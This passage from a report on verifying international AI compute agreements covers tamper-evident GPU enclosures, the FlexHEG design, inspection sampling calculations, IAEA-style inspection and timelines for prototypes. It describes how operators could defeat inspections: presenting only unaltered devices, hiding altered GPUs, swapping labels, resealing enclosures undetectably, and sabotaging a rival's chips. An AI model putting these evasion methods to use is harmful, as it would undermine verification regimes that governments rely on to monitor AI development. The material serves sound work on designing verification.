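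One option is to encrypt the GPU's firmware with a key that disappears when somebody opens the enclosure. But the state would need only one decrypted copy of the firmware for all its GPUs, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. They also consider physically destroying the chip. Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through it, and manufacturers could add them to existing designs. Fuse-like elements spread throughout the chip could disable it permanently, but they would have to be part of the chip from the start. A thin reactive layer could burn through the chip's components.

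Any of these would give attackers a new target. A state that secretly controlled the trigger could disable a rival's GPUs, a form of sabotage that Petrie and Aarne list among the threats to FlexHEG.

The claim correctly states the minimum each purpose requires, but it understates how much a tamper response helps verification. A broken seal reveals tampering only when someone inspects it. A GPU that erases its key when opened can no longer answer challenges, so an authority on another continent would notice the missing answers the next day. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar scheme in which each accelerator regularly sends an "all OK" signal and an investigator follows up on any that stop.

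### How many devices to inspect

As with the dummy servers, inspectors need to check only a random sample of the devices. But a nonce always exposes a dummy, whereas an inspector looking for tampering may miss it. If a fraction f of the devices are altered and an inspection of an altered device reveals the tampering with probability q, each random inspection succeeds with probability fq. The chance that at least one of n independent inspections succeeds is then

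1 − (1 − fq)^n.

For a 95% chance of success, set this equal to 0.95 and solve for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − fq) ≈ 3 / (fq).

If 1% of the devices are altered and inspections always detect the alteration, n is about 298. If inspections detect it only half the time, n is about 598.

| Fraction altered | Inspections needed, q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 58 | 298 |
| 1% | 298 | 598 | 2,994 |
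| 0.1% | 2,994 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

Only the product fq matters, so an inspector with a crude test can make up for it by inspecting more devices. The size of the fleet barely matters. About 298 perfect inspections are enough whether 1% means 41 of the company's 4,096 GPUs or 10,000 of a country's million. (For the small fleet the exact number is 288, because the inspector wouldn't check the same GPU twice.)

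The formula fails if the company chooses which devices the inspector sees. It could alter 41 GPUs and present 298 of the others, with no chance of discovery. It could also let the inspector choose but claim that the altered GPUs were lost or away for repair, as Petrie and Aarne expect companies to do. The inspector should therefore pick identities from the chip registry just before the visit and treat an unexplained absence as a failed inspection. Each GPU should also sign a nonce on the spot, in case the company has moved labels between them.

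It also fails if the inspections share a weakness. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company has found an undetectable way to open and reseal the enclosure. On average q is at most 0.5, but the 598 inspections are no longer independent, because the method defeats either all of them or none. More inspections can't raise the chance of catching the company above 50%. Using several kinds of test would help more than repeating the same one.

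Inspectors also need a way to confirm their findings. If an inspection wrongly reports tampering in one in 1,000 honest devices, 298 inspections of a fleet with no tampered devices have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false report of tampering.

### Should the standard be inspection?

Ansari prefers tamper evidence to tamper-proofing, following the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, such as 8 kg of plutonium, early enough for other states to react. For weapon-ready plutonium, their traditional goal is to detect a loss within about a month.

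Ansari bases his case on what different attackers can do. Commercial companies would mostly try software tricks, and existing protections such as signed firmware can deal with many of these. Better-funded groups outside government could also measure a chip's power use or glitch it, and evasion has to cost them more than compliance. States have laboratories that can edit or probe individual circuits, but he considers doing this to thousands of chips economically implausible. If they tried, inspections, examination of sample chips or inconsistencies in a registry could reveal it. He worries more about a state that plants a flaw during design or manufacture, since it would affect a whole production run.

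Inspection also gives the verifier an advantage over most defenders, who have to stop every attack. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a paper from MIRI, an AI safety research institute in California, considers a Prover who agrees to monitoring but will exploit any gap that carries little risk. This Prover loses if the verifier catches it even once.

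The argument that attacks don't scale is only partly convincing. It holds for attacks that use ion beams or probes, but the memory-bus attacks on server CPUs cost only a few dollars per GPU, and an enclosure that left out the CPU and its memory would not prevent them. The argument also fails where many chips share a secret.

Ansari himself notes several weaknesses in the nuclear comparison. Chips aren't radioactive, so border detectors can't find them. The IAEA works with the consent of its members and can't shut down their facilities. The nuclear system took decades to build. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them.

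The copying problem affects timing most. Nuclear inspectors hope to give warning before a state finishes turning diverted material into a bomb, but confiscating GPUs won't remove a model that has already been trained. An inspection standard for chips would therefore need to specify how much tampering matters and how quickly inspectors must detect it.

For example, 2,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about 58 days, so a treaty might aim for a 95% chance of detecting 2,000 altered GPUs within 30 days. In a country with a million accelerators, f would be 0.2%. If each inspection of an altered GPU has a 50% chance of missing the tampering, the formula gives about 2,994 inspections, or 100 a day. Detecting 20,000 altered GPUs in the same period would take only about ten a day. A treaty with a higher threshold would be much easier to enforce, but inspectors would need power meters or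 remote alarms to help catch smaller violations.

### Guarding the building instead

Petrie and Aarne note that, at the extreme, the secure enclosure could be an entire data centre. Some proposals take roughly this approach. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for double-door entrances that stop people from following others in, protected cabling, and shielded racks for the most sensitive systems. It is meant to protect AI models, so it assumes the operator is on the defender's side. The Malaysian company could therefore meet this standard and still let its own technicians open the GPUs.

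The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* addresses the case where the parties don't trust each other. Guards, access controls and inspections would keep monitoring devices correctly wired, and nobody would have to inspect the silicon in depth. The parties could in principle use off-the-shelf parts with existing AI hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* lists similar methods that monitor network traffic outside the chip as alternatives to tamper-proof enclosures.

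This approach could start sooner and would avoid the problems of fitting a box around a hot chip. But the guards would have to answer to the verifier, or to both sides jointly, and stay as long as the agreement lasted. A state might accept a few of another country's inspectors at one large site more easily than at hundreds of small ones.

### Prototypes and timelines

Most of these ideas for accelerators exist only on paper. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use, but it implements only part of the design. In April 2026, Ansari reported that nobody had manufactured FlexHEG or the other leading design for an on-chip off-switch, or tested either against physical attack. Nobody can therefore say how long a FlexHEG enclosure would withstand a skilled attacker, or estimate q for an inspector who examined one.

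Researchers have tested a component that detects intrusion by sending radio waves around the inside of an enclosure and sensing changes in the reflections, but according to Petrie and Aarne, the tests had used only metal probes. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a BSides Las Vegas conference talk, reports mixed results from destroying an older Nvidia GPU with small explosives. The method still has safety and permit problems.

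The start-up TamperSec says its enclosures prevent even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. This claim appears in a LessWrong post by jonathan h advertising jobs at the company. A job advertisement is weak evidence for such a strong claim, and independent attempts to break the enclosures would be much more informative.

Estimates of the time and money needed vary with the goal:

- **A tamper-evident enclosure.** Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years, with a solution ready to deploy in one to three years.
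- **A working FlexHEG system.** They budgeted $10 million to $100 million for an outside team. If it proved easy to integrate with current hardware, deployment could follow within two to four years. Otherwise it would have to wait for new accelerators.
- **A mature prototype.** Ammann and Dalrymple proposed a three-year public programme costing about $30 million. It would demonstrate the technology in a realistic setting and then hand it over to industry.

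Ansari estimates that mechanisms inside the chip would take five and a half to eight years in total, the same as purpose-built meters. If work had begun when his paper appeared in April 2026, it would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. He worries that governments may by then have lost the power to require such hardware, because advanced chipmaking will have spread beyond the few companies that now dominate it. He expects them to lose that power in about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. Tamper-evident boxes for existing accelerators could arrive well before 2032, which is another reason to begin with inspections.
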